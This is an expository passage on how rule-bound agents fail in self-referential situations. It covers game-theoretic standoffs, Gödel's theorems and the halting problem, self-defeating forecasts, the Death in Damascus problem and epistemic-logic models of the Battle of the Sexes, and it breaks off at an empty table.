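# Limits of rule-bound agents in self-referential and reflexive situations

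## Rule-bound agents and reflexive situations

A decision rule takes facts and returns a choice. In some situations, the facts depend on what the agent will choose or on what others expect it to choose. A rule that works well elsewhere may then give no answer or more than one. For example, two cars might face each other on a one-lane street, each running the same program: go if the other car will not go, and otherwise wait.

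Each car is a rule-bound agent, meaning that a stated procedure determines every choice it makes from the information it has. The procedure may randomise. A car that goes with probability one half is as rule-bound as one that always goes, because the rule fixes the probability.

In a reflexive situation, the facts an agent must know in order to choose depend on its own choice, or on predictions of that choice. A car approaching a fallen tree does not face this problem, because it can measure the tree and the tree stays as it is while the car decides. When the car meets another car, it has to find out what the other will do, and the other's move depends on a forecast of what the first will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, sending button presses and receiving pictures, so he never has to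 appear in his own model of the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve, so she has to reason about her own action as part of that environment.

### The street as a game

*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game called Leader, in which two drivers want to enter a busy road from opposite sides of an intersection. Its payoffs fit the one-lane street well. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with car A's number first.

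| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Car A waits | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice with the best outcome for that player, given what the others do. A does best to go if B waits (4 against 2) and to wait if B goes (3 against 1). So the program in each car amounts to an instruction to play the best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others. The table has two in which nobody randomises, one where A goes while B waits and one where B goes while A waits. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one combination "counters" another when each player's choice in the first is a best response to the other players' choices in the second. An equilibrium counters itself, so it is a fixed point, a prediction or choice that remains correct once everyone has responded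 to it. If both cars are told that A will go and B will wait, they do as forecast, but if they are told that both will wait, both go.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies, which are choices made at random with stated probabilities. The proof defines a mapping that takes any combination of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the options that would have given a higher payoff. The equilibria are exactly the combinations that this mapping leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous mapping of this sort leaves at least one combination unchanged. The theorem does not show how to find an equilibrium. Nash works one out by hand for a small three-player poker game, where the only equilibrium has the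 first player open on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308.

Nash also showed that a game with interchangeable players has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. On the street, that strategy is a coin toss. If B goes with probability p, and the ranks in the table are treated as amounts, A expects 4 − 3p from going and 2 + p from waiting, which are equal when p is one half. Two cars that each toss a fair coin are therefore in equilibrium, but they collide a quarter of the time, both wait another quarter, and average 2.5 each, which is less than either gets when one gives way to the other. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, prove that a symmetric game with two options per player also always has an equilibrium without randomising. On this street, one car goes and the other waits in each of those equilibria.

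### Four different failures

Small changes to the cars produce four quite different failures, which is probably one reason why people run them together.

Suppose the cars are exact copies, see mirror images of the same scene, and cannot randomise. They run the same program on the same input, so they either both go or both wait. Either way, each car would have done better to do the opposite, given what the other did, so no stable answer exists. A starker example is a single driver who hears a forecast of his next turn and always does the opposite, which makes every forecast he hears wrong. Neither example conflicts with Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium only when players can randomise.

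If the cars differ in a way that lets them act differently, "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" both satisfy the two programs, and the rule does not determine which one occurs. Nash called a game solvable only if players could take their parts from different equilibria and still end up in equilibrium. This game is not solvable in that sense, because if each car plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash.

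The ambiguity remains even when the agents have good information. *Elements of Game Theory* considers human drivers, while *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a case in which one automated car finds debris on its side of the road. The game has two equilibria, so it is unclear what each car should do even though both know each other's specifications. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) proves something similar for two vehicles on a grid two rows deep. One vehicle keeps advancing along the upper row while the other moves out of its way. The vehicles can swap these policies and still be in equilibrium, so the analysis cannot determine in advance which of them yields. A convention can determine who yields. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), cars meet at a parking-lot entrance too narrow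 for two, and the car that is leaving has priority. Following that protocol is an equilibrium, but the priority comes from the protocol and not from the payoffs.

A third kind of failure occurs when a question has exactly one correct answer but the agent cannot derive it. This failure involves neither instability nor a choice among equilibria. For example, an agent must bet on whether a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers. The equation has none, but the agent's axioms are too weak to prove this. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, explains why such equations exist even for ZFC, the standard axiom system of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent and proves only true theorems about whole numbers, then there is a specific polynomial equation, which someone could in principle write down, such that ZFC proves neither that it has a solution nor that it has none. The equation has no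 solution, because if it had one, writing the solution out and checking the arithmetic would give a ZFC proof that it exists. This argument is not itself a ZFC proof that there is no solution, because it relies on the initial assumption about ZFC, which ZFC cannot prove.

Finally, suppose each car has a simulator. To predict what B will do, A runs a copy of B's program. That program starts by running a copy of A's, which starts by running a copy of B's, and so on without end. This is an infinite regress, in which A predicts B by predicting B's prediction of A. The procedure is a bad way to analyze the situation, which is otherwise easy to work out because the payoff table has only four cells.

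An endless procedure and an underivable answer can occur together. Poonen describes a searcher who looks for a proof of a statement by day and for a proof of its negation by night. If neither proof exists, the search goes on forever. But the two failures need different remedies. A time limit would end the search without producing a proof, and stronger axioms would not help the two simulators. For the other two failures, tossing a coin can supply a stable answer where there was none, and a priority rule can choose among several. Calling all four failures "undecidable" makes it hard to tell which remedy to try.

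### Gödel's theorems

The standard results about underivable answers are Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. They concern formal systems, that is, sets of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check whether any given text is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorems are these:

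1. Any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement in its own language neither proved nor refuted.
2. No such system can prove its own consistency.

The proof of the first theorem uses self-reference, the property of a sentence, program or belief that is directly or indirectly about itself. Given a system F, Gödel's method mechanically builds a sentence G that F proves equivalent to the statement "F does not prove G." If F proved G, the proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G is provable. By the equivalence, F would then prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. Showing that F does not refute G requires either a slightly stronger assumption than consistency or a slightly different sentence, which J. Barkley Rosser supplied in 1936.

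Gödel's theorem concerns provability in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to say, as people often do, that he found truths nobody can ever prove. If G is added to F as an axiom, the enlarged system proves G in one line, although it has another sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem also does not apply to some useful systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its language, and so can the elementary theory of the real numbers and Euclidean geometry. Gödel's theorem therefore does not limit an agent that can express all its decisions in one of these systems, as two cars comparing four payoffs easily can.

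### The halting problem

The corresponding result about computation is the undecidability of the halting problem: given any program and any input, decide whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. The proof takes a few lines, here in the form given by Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

Suppose a program H can always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Let q be a program that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops at once. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H determines that q stops, and stops if H determines that q loops forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

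The program q is like the contrary driver, except that it contains its own forecaster. Hamkins and Nenu quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sees in it an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because anyone who could work out what they would do in ten seconds could then do something else.

The proof shows that every candidate for H fails on some program, though a different candidate may handle that program correctly. It does not show that any program's behaviour is unknowable. For any actual candidate, we can build the corresponding q. If the candidate answers that q will stop, q loops. If the candidate never answers, q waits for it forever. In both cases, an outside observer can see that q never stops.

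The result also holds when no data is missing. Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017), in *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, follow Charles Bennett in using this point to distinguish undecidability from chaos. Small errors in what an observer knows about a chaotic system's starting state grow over time, whereas some questions about an undecidable system's long-run behaviour can't be answered even by an observer who knows its starting state completely. Prokopenko and colleagues trace undecidability to three ingredients: programs can serve as data for other programs, the computation has unlimited space, and the system can negate, which allows q to do the opposite of what H predicts.

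### Two meanings of "undecidable"

An undecidable sentence, such as Gödel's G, is one that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. An undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, is a class of yes-or-no questions for which no single algorithm answers every case correctly, though individual cases may be easy.

A single yes-or-no question can never be an undecidable problem. Poonen explains that one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends the point to any finite number of questions. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, and a program that prints from the correct list decides the problem. Whether this car will go on this street today is therefore decidable, however badly the car's own program handles the question. Only a problem covering an infinite family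 of cars and streets could be undecidable.

An undecidable problem can yield sentences that a formal system neither proves nor refutes. Suppose that one program can list the system's axioms, and that another turns each case of the problem into a sentence that the system proves only if the answer is yes and refutes only if the answer is no. If the system settled all of these sentences, a machine could decide the problem by listing theorems until the right sentence or its negation appeared. So if the problem is undecidable, the system must leave some of the sentences unsettled. Poonen notes that it must leave infinitely many unsettled, since a program could store a finite number of exceptions in a table. An unprovable sentence does not imply an undecidable problem, because it is only one case and a program could store its answer. The title of *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*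 (2026) describes a mismatch of this kind for a property of quantum systems.

### What happens anyway

If both programs keep running without a result, both cars stay still, and an observer could easily conclude that both have decided to wait. Neither has, because each program tells its car to wait only if the other goes, and neither car is going. The physical facts are complete and consistent, so for any outcome we should ask whether the agent's rule recommended it.

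Designers usually give a program a default action for when its reasoning ends without a conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take five dollars or ten and spends some time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that five is better, it takes five, and otherwise it takes ten. When a short search finds nothing, the agent makes the right choice without having compared the two amounts. (A long enough search goes wrong in a way that involves Löb's theorem.) *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) uses a similar default for vehicle standoffs. In its simulations, a car that detects a deadlock may accelerate with probability 0.25, explicitly without following a Nash equilibrium.

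The default and the random start are lines in the program like any others, so in one sense the rule did recommend them, and an agent with such lines is still rule-bound. But the procedure as a whole differs from the standard it applies, which for the cars is to do what is best given what the other does. By that standard, the identical cars act wrongly whatever they do. A car that goes while the other waits acts rightly, but it would also have acted rightly by waiting while the other went. The agent with the unprovable equation may bet correctly by default but have no grounds for the bet. The cars that simulate each other have a sound standard, but their programs never apply it.

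## Predictions and choices that defeat themselves

When the two identical cars met on the one-lane street, each would have done better to make the other move. The same problem can arise between agents that aren't copies, whenever one gains by matching the other and the other gains by avoiding the match. An option is pure if the agent takes it without randomising. A situation has no stable pure answer when, for every combination of pure options, somebody would have a reason to switch once everyone expected that combination.

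### Holmes and Moriarty

In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, sees him leave and hires a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will probably kill Holmes.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern used the story in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, which Moriarty can also work out. Morgenstern later concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not further thinking, can end the chain.

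In 1944 Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann replaced the arbitrary decision with a calculated one. They gave each outcome a payoff to Moriarty, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible.

| | Holmes leaves at Dover | Holmes leaves at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

The −50 represents Holmes making a clean escape to the Continent, and the 0 represents him being alive but still in England. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out that these weights are subjective, although the decision calculated from them is not. No cell is stable, because Holmes would want to change his choice in either cell marked 100, and Moriarty would want to change his in the other two.

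Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q. If Holmes leaves at Dover, Moriarty averages 100q − 50(1 − q), or 150q − 50. If Holmes leaves at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 100(1 − q). Holmes will choose whichever is lower, so Moriarty does best by making them equal, with q = 3/5. If Holmes leaves at Dover with probability r, Moriarty averages 100r by going to Dover and 100 − 150r by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes makes these equal with r = 2/5. So Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, Holmes leaves at Canterbury with probability 3/5, and Moriarty averages 40.

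Knowing Holmes's odds would not help Moriarty, because either station would still be worth 40 to him on average. A fair coin would be a worse choice for Holmes, since Moriarty could then average 50 by always going to Dover. Holmes is still far from safe, because when both men use the right odds, they get off at the same station with probability 0.48. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past, which is the most likely of the four outcomes, with probability 0.36.

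The remedy works only if Moriarty can't foresee how the coin will land. It also assumes that Holmes has a reason to keep to the exact odds. At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the options he randomises over, so he would do equally well, on average, with any other odds. Rasmusen (2005) shows this in a game between a government and a pauper. If the pauper looks for work with probability 0.2, the government does equally well however often it gives aid. Holmes still has a good reason to keep to his odds, because they hold Moriarty to an average of 40 whatever Moriarty does. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, the equilibrium odds need not provide this guarantee.

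*An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) explains that the probabilities can also be read as shares of a population in which each person always makes the same choice, so nobody has to toss a coin. This reading makes sense for a game that many people play many times, but it offers little guidance to two men who play once.

### Defying a predictor

If Holmes decides by tossing a coin, his choice is exactly as unpredictable as the toss. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person could be unpredictable in principle without any randomness. He described a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. This person knows what information the predictor has and can calculate what it implies before choosing.

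Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option *a*. The chooser, who can draw the same conclusion, takes a different option, so the information implied something false. The predictor's information therefore either contains an error or implies nothing about which option the chooser will take.

Social scientists already knew that announcing a forecast can make it wrong, and the natural remedy is to keep the forecast secret. Scriven meant to rule out that remedy, since his chooser works out the forecast without hearing it. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He did not take this to refute determinism, because someone might explain the choice exactly afterward even though nobody could have inferred it beforehand.

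Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection, which a sceptic might raise, that a person would have to do what we predicted if we really knew everything about him. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an all-knowing predictor would have announced, so after ten rounds the chance that none matched is less than one in a thousand. Scriven could therefore be practically certain that he had defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

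*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) objects that Scriven's argument needs an unstated premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. A failed prediction shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor had everything a predictor could need, including enough time. The chooser also needs enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the predictor has to work out the result of the chooser's calculation, which in turn depends on the predictor's.

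Suppose a predictor and a chooser each need at least one more step of calculation than the other has in order to finish. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the chooser has 900, the predictor finishes, the chooser does not, and the prediction can come true. If the chooser has 1,100 steps instead, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. They cannot both finish, however many steps each has. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that real predictors and choosers would differ in this respect.

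Scriven could instead have imagined a chooser with no limit on calculation. But if such a chooser is possible, then so is a predictor with no limit, and neither ever finishes calculating unless the hidden premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They accepted only that for every predictor there is some possible chooser who defeats it, which is also the form of the halting proof. Scriven wanted the much stronger claim that a single chooser defeats every possible predictor.

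This reply seems right about secret predictions, but it doesn't work against announced ones, because a chooser who hears the forecast has nothing to calculate. The chooser also doesn't need free will in any deep sense. The contrary driver could be a simple machine, and *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* makes the general point that determinism alone doesn't prevent predictions from being defied.

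### Forecasts that people read

Election polls and price forecasts can still be reliably correct after they are announced, because a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a forecast before publishing it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did the political scientist Herbert Simon in a paper of the same year.

If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome once people have responded to it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both of the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used in his proof, to show that a correct forecast exists if R is bounded and continuous. When the forecast is a single percentage, a graph is enough to show this. The curve of outcomes against forecasts starts on or above the diagonal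 where the two are equal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 100. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, and the point where they meet is a correct forecast.

A variant of the economist W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem (1994) shows how a jump can make a correct forecast impossible. One hundred people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. In Arthur's version people make their own forecasts, but suppose instead that a newspaper publishes one and everybody believes it. If the forecast is below 60, all 100 go, and if it is 60 or more, nobody goes. Every forecast is wrong because the curve drops from 100 to 0 at 60 without touching the diagonal.

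Now suppose the bar-goers differ in how much crowding they can stand. One goes only if the forecast is below 1, another only if it is below 2, and so on up to 100. A forecast of P then brings out 100 − P people, so a forecast of 50 comes true. Differences among people have smoothed out the response. (A headcount can never be strictly continuous, but with gradual responses in a large crowd the error is small.)

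Randomising can also fix the original version. If people who read a forecast of exactly 60 are indifferent about going, each can go with probability 0.6, and attendance will average 60. Randomising fills in the jump in the curve, but the forecast is right only on average and would miss by about four people on a typical night.

Scriven thought that jumps in how voters respond to polls were common in elections, because 50 per cent is where a poll changes from predicting that a candidate will lose to predicting that he will win. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent with no poll, but 5 per cent of the electorate will desert him if a poll shows him winning. He then gets 47 per cent if the forecast is above 50, and 52 per cent otherwise, so no published forecast can be correct, even about who wins. If only 1 per cent would desert him, a forecast of 51 comes true. A correct forecast exists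 only if the deserters are fewer than his margin above 50 per cent.

Palacio-Vera stresses that even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose 75 of the bar-goers ignore the newspaper and always go, while the other 25 have tolerances spread evenly up to 100. The correct forecast is then 80. If the forecaster assumed that everyone believed the newspaper, it would print 50, and 88 people would turn up. Scriven added that Simon's forecaster succeeds only by knowing how the voters would vote without a forecast and how they respond to one, neither of which the voters know. A rich voter who wanted to spoil the forecast could pay for the same research.

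Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. In Palacio-Vera's more hopeful model, some people do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. When there are enough of these people and everyone revises expectations after each error, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The forecaster does not need to know how many people believe the public forecast.

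### Death in Damascus

A prediction can also defeat itself when only one person is choosing and has no wish to be contrary. In a 1978 paper, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him to expect a visit the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that the appointment had always been in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper supposed that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city he chooses and lives if it does not.

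Gibbard and Harper used the case to examine causal decision theory, in which an agent rates each option by what it would cause, given the agent's current beliefs about the facts it cannot affect. The man cannot change what is in the book. If he thinks it probably lists Damascus, he does better to go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so he does better to stay in Damascus. Neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best to an agent who has settled on it.

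Suppose survival is worth 10, the journey subtracts 1, and the predictions are perfect. Let p be the man's credence (his degree of belief) that he will travel. Because the predictions are perfect, p is also his credence that the book has Aleppo. Staying saves him if the book has Aleppo, so it is worth 10p. Travelling saves him if the book has Damascus, so it is worth 10(1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p. If p is 0.2, travelling looks better by 7 to 2, which makes him more confident that he will travel. If p is 0.7, staying looks better by 7 to 2, which makes him less confident that he will travel. Both options are worth 4.5 when p is 0.45.

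This process of revising beliefs in light of one's own deliberation is called deliberation dynamics, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed it in the 1980s. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous adjustment always reaches the balance point in cases like this, whereas adjustment in separate steps may swing back and forth. Suppose that at each step the man adds to p a fixed fraction of the amount by which travelling looks better than staying. If he starts at 0.9 and the fraction is 0.02, p falls to 0.72, then 0.61, then 0.55, and approaches 0.45. If the fraction is 0.1, p alternates between 0.9 and 0 forever. Whether he reaches a stable state of mind therefore depends on how strongly he reacts to his own reasoning, as well as on the problem he faces.

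### What to do at the balance point

A credence of 0.45 is a belief about what he will do, so he still has to choose a city. Skyrms did not require the man to reach the balance point before choosing. If he has to act sooner, he should go by the values he has just calculated, because they are his best estimates. Armendt defends the same view. On this view, causal decision theory always gives the man an answer, but it can depend on when he runs out of time. In the example that swings between 0.9 and 0, he stays in Damascus if the deadline comes after an even number of steps and goes to Aleppo if it comes after an odd number.

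Frank Arntzenius (2008) held that an ideally rational person would have balanced beliefs from the start, and so must be at the balance point when he decides. He also treated having those beliefs as performing the corresponding mixed act, which here means travelling with probability 0.45. James Joyce (2012) instead argued that a rational agent uses all the relevant evidence he can get for free, and that each step of deliberation gives the man such evidence about what is in the book. When deliberation gives him no more evidence, he is at the balance point and may pick either city.

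Armendt objects that deliberation usually takes time and effort, and that the balance point can be very hard to find when payoffs and probabilities are less tidy than here. Joyce would accept that someone may stop early if continuing would take too much time or effort. In practice the three views agree more than one might expect. Anyone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie can skip it and pick an option.

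Whichever city the man chooses, he will then have reason to think the other would have been better. Arntzenius counts this foreseeable regret against a choice, and he thinks the balance point avoids it. Armendt and Joyce do not count it against a choice, which seems more natural when every pure option leads to regret.

The philosopher Andy Egan (2007) thought that some unstable cases refute causal decision theory. In one of them, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks that she is a good shot and that she probably won't shoot. She also knows that most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Given her initial beliefs, causal decision theory favours shooting. Egan and the people he asked found it obvious that she should not shoot, because someone who decides to shoot should confidently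 expect to miss.

Armendt replies that Egan holds Mary to a recommendation based on beliefs she no longer has. Once she leans towards shooting and suspects she has the lesion, causal decision theory favours holding back. If she then leans towards holding back, she has reason to think her aim is good, and shooting looks better again. Egan's intuition depends on stopping this process after one step, with no reason given for stopping there.

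This answers the charge that causal decision theory recommends an act Mary expects to turn out badly, but it does not fully explain the intuition. At the balance point, shooting and not shooting are equally good, while Egan's informants thought only one was rational. Joyce suggested that fear of loss might explain the difference. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* applies deliberation dynamics to people who dislike risk, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

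A version with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose shooters hit with probability 0.1, and people who hold back would have hit with probability 0.9. On the ordinary calculation, Mary's balance point is a credence of 0.5 that she will shoot. Now suppose she squares her probability of hitting when she values shooting, which is one way of being averse to risk on Buchak's theory. She then needs a 71 per cent chance of hitting before shooting is as good as holding back, and the balance point falls to a credence of about 0.24. That is closer to what Egan's informants thought, although the two options still tie at the balance point.

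### Paying for a coin

Holmes escaped his regress by tossing a coin, and Harper pointed out that this also works in the Death in Damascus problem. When travel costs nothing, choosing each city with equal probability is ratifiable. Paul Weirich imagined a Death who knows when someone is using a coin and finds him wherever he is. Armendt regards this as an extra restriction on what the man can do. He also warns against adding an option to a problem and then claiming to have solved it.

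In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed used the coin to object to causal decision theory. Suppose travel is free, Death predicts ordinary decisions perfectly but not coin tosses, and a coin costs 1. A man who pays for the coin has an even chance of living, which is worth 5, or 4 after subtracting the price of the coin. A man who chooses for himself is sure to die. Yet under causal decision theory, paying for the coin is never the best option. If the man thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, going to either is worth 5. If he thinks one city is more likely to be named, going to the other is worth more than 5.

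In *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that this leaves out how a person's preferences change during deliberation. A man who reasons this way and begins to favour Damascus will see Aleppo as the better choice, so he can't rationally settle on either city. The only stable state appears to be exact indecision between them, with certainty that he won't use the coin.

How the man fares then depends largely on what being undecided involves. If a random process in his head settles the matter and Death can't foresee the result, he gets the benefit of the coin without paying for it. If Death can foresee it, the man dies, having turned down an even chance of living that would have cost him only a small fee. Schwarz observes that Skyrms sometimes writes as if being undecided were just having certain credences about what one will do, with no further process that turns them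 into an act. Ahmed's objection still applies on that reading.

*Death in Damascus* reports a related objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, put to Joyce. When the man chooses a city, he can also pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At the balance point, he gives each entry in the book a probability of one half, so the ticket looks worth $5.50 and he buys it. But the predictions are perfect, so he knows he will die whichever city he chooses. A causal decision theorist can reply that the ticket is no stranger than the rest of the case, since the man values it the same way he values the cities. This reply is consistent, but the man still buys a ticket that he knows will not pay out.

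Evidential decision theory avoids both results. It rates each option by how good the outcome should be given that the agent takes it. By that measure, choosing a city oneself means death, while the coin gives an even chance of life, so the coin is worth buying and the ticket is not. Without a coin, the evidentialist expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the cost of the journey. This choice is stable because he expects the book to match whatever he does. Causal decision theorists object that the book's contents are already fixed, so if it names Damascus, travelling would save him.

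### A program that bets on itself

An agent can face the same difficulty even when no other agent is involved. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a program that chooses between two options. One pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the program takes the sure 1/2 in this same decision, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program does not randomise, always takes the best option, and knows every logical and mathematical fact, including what it will choose. If it knows it will take the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the sure 1/2. Either way it would not be taking the best option, so no such program can exist.

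Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption that the program knows everything and have it learn from repeated decisions. The program considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the program itself estimates, the program may keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis does badly in repeated tests. The program's estimates also must not exceed, on average and in the long run, the rewards it receives.

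One hypothesis recommends the sure 1/2 and predicts a reward of exactly 1/2. This prediction is always correct, so the program must eventually expect at least 1/2 and therefore average at least 1/2 in the long run. The other option always gives 0 when the program takes it, so the program has to take the sure 1/2 almost every time. It can do this without contradiction because it never works out what the other option would have given. It learns only that taking that option has given 0.

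## Games with several solutions and no rule for choosing between them

Two people want to spend a day together. Player 1 would rather play a board game and player 2 would rather go hiking, but each prefers the other's outing to a day alone. They must choose separately, without talking first. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. *Prediction/Decision Making in Epistemic Logic* (Hu, 2014) describes it with these two outings, and *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation* (Hu and Kaneko, 2014) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's first.

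| | Player 2 plays | Player 2 hikes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 hikes | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Unlike Holmes and Moriarty, who had no stable pair of pure choices, these two players have two such pairs. They can both play the board game or both hike, and the payoff table gives them no basis for choosing which equilibrium to aim for. Hu and Kaneko formalized this familiar difficulty as a theorem. A player who knows both sets of payoffs, reasons without error and believes that the other player reasons in the same way can prove neither that the board game is a possible decision for him nor that it isn't.

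### Interchangeable equilibria

The one-lane street was unsolvable in Nash's sense because the cars could follow different equilibria and crash. A set of equilibria avoids this problem if it is interchangeable, meaning that whenever (s, t) and (s′, t′) belong to the set, so does (s, t′). If a game has equilibria and the set of all of them is interchangeable, that set is the game's solution. The Battle of the Sexes is also unsolvable, because both players get 0 if they follow different equilibria.

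A game can have many equilibria and still be solvable. If two clerks can each fill in a form in blue or black ink and nobody minds which, all four combinations are equilibria, and neither clerk needs to predict the other. A game with equilibria but no solution still has what Nash called subsolutions, which are interchangeable sets of equilibria that are not part of any larger interchangeable set. The Battle of the Sexes has two, each containing a single equilibrium.

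Hu and Kaneko (2012), in *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability*, derived these sets from a test that each player applies. A player accepts an option only if it is best against every option the other might accept, and he assumes that the other applies the same test. In a solvable game, the solution is the single largest pair of sets that passes this test. In an unsolvable game with equilibria, several pairs pass and cannot be enlarged without failing the test, and these are the subsolutions.

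### What the player believes

The 2014 proof puts this test inside a formal logic of belief. Write B₁(A) for "player 1 believes A" and I₁(s) for "s is a possible final decision for player 1". Both players believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and neither believes a contradiction. Three axioms govern player 1's decisions:

1. If I₁(s) and B₂(I₂(t)), then s is a best response to t. Player 1's possible decisions must be best against everything he predicts.
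2. If I₁(s), then B₂(I₂(t)) for at least one t. Player 1 has no possible decision unless he predicts something.
3. If I₁(s), then B₂(B₁(I₁(s))). Player 2 correctly predicts any decision that player 1 might make.

All three axioms are player 1's beliefs, so B₂(I₂(t)) is his prediction about player 2, and the third axiom is his view of how well she predicts him.

To make a prediction, player 1 supposes that player 2 follows the same axioms with the roles exchanged. Those axioms mention her predictions of him, so he also has to suppose that she believes he follows his own axioms, and so on. If N₁ and N₂ are the two players' axioms, his beliefs form the infinite list B₁(N₁), B₁B₂(N₂), B₁B₂B₁(N₁), and so on.

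A similar regress kept the two simulators in the street running forever. Hu and Kaneko avoid this by introducing an operator, Ir₁(N₁; N₂), that stands for the whole list. It implies the first two entries and B₁B₂(Ir₁(N₁; N₂)), which contains the operator again and so yields the later entries. It is the weakest formula with this property, so it adds nothing beyond the list. The player can then reason about infinitely many beliefs in a proof of finite length. If we assume that beliefs are always true, the operator amounts to common knowledge, in which both players know something, both know that they both know it, and so on.

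Player 1 has a similar unending list of beliefs about the payoffs. A player with no possible decisions would trivially satisfy the three axioms, so Hu and Kaneko also require the possible decisions to include as much as the axioms allow. All these beliefs together form Δ. Option s is recommended if B₁(I₁(s)) is provable from Δ, and rejected if B₁(not I₁(s)) is provable from Δ.

### Three games

Hu and Kaneko's first game has exactly one equilibrium.

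| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
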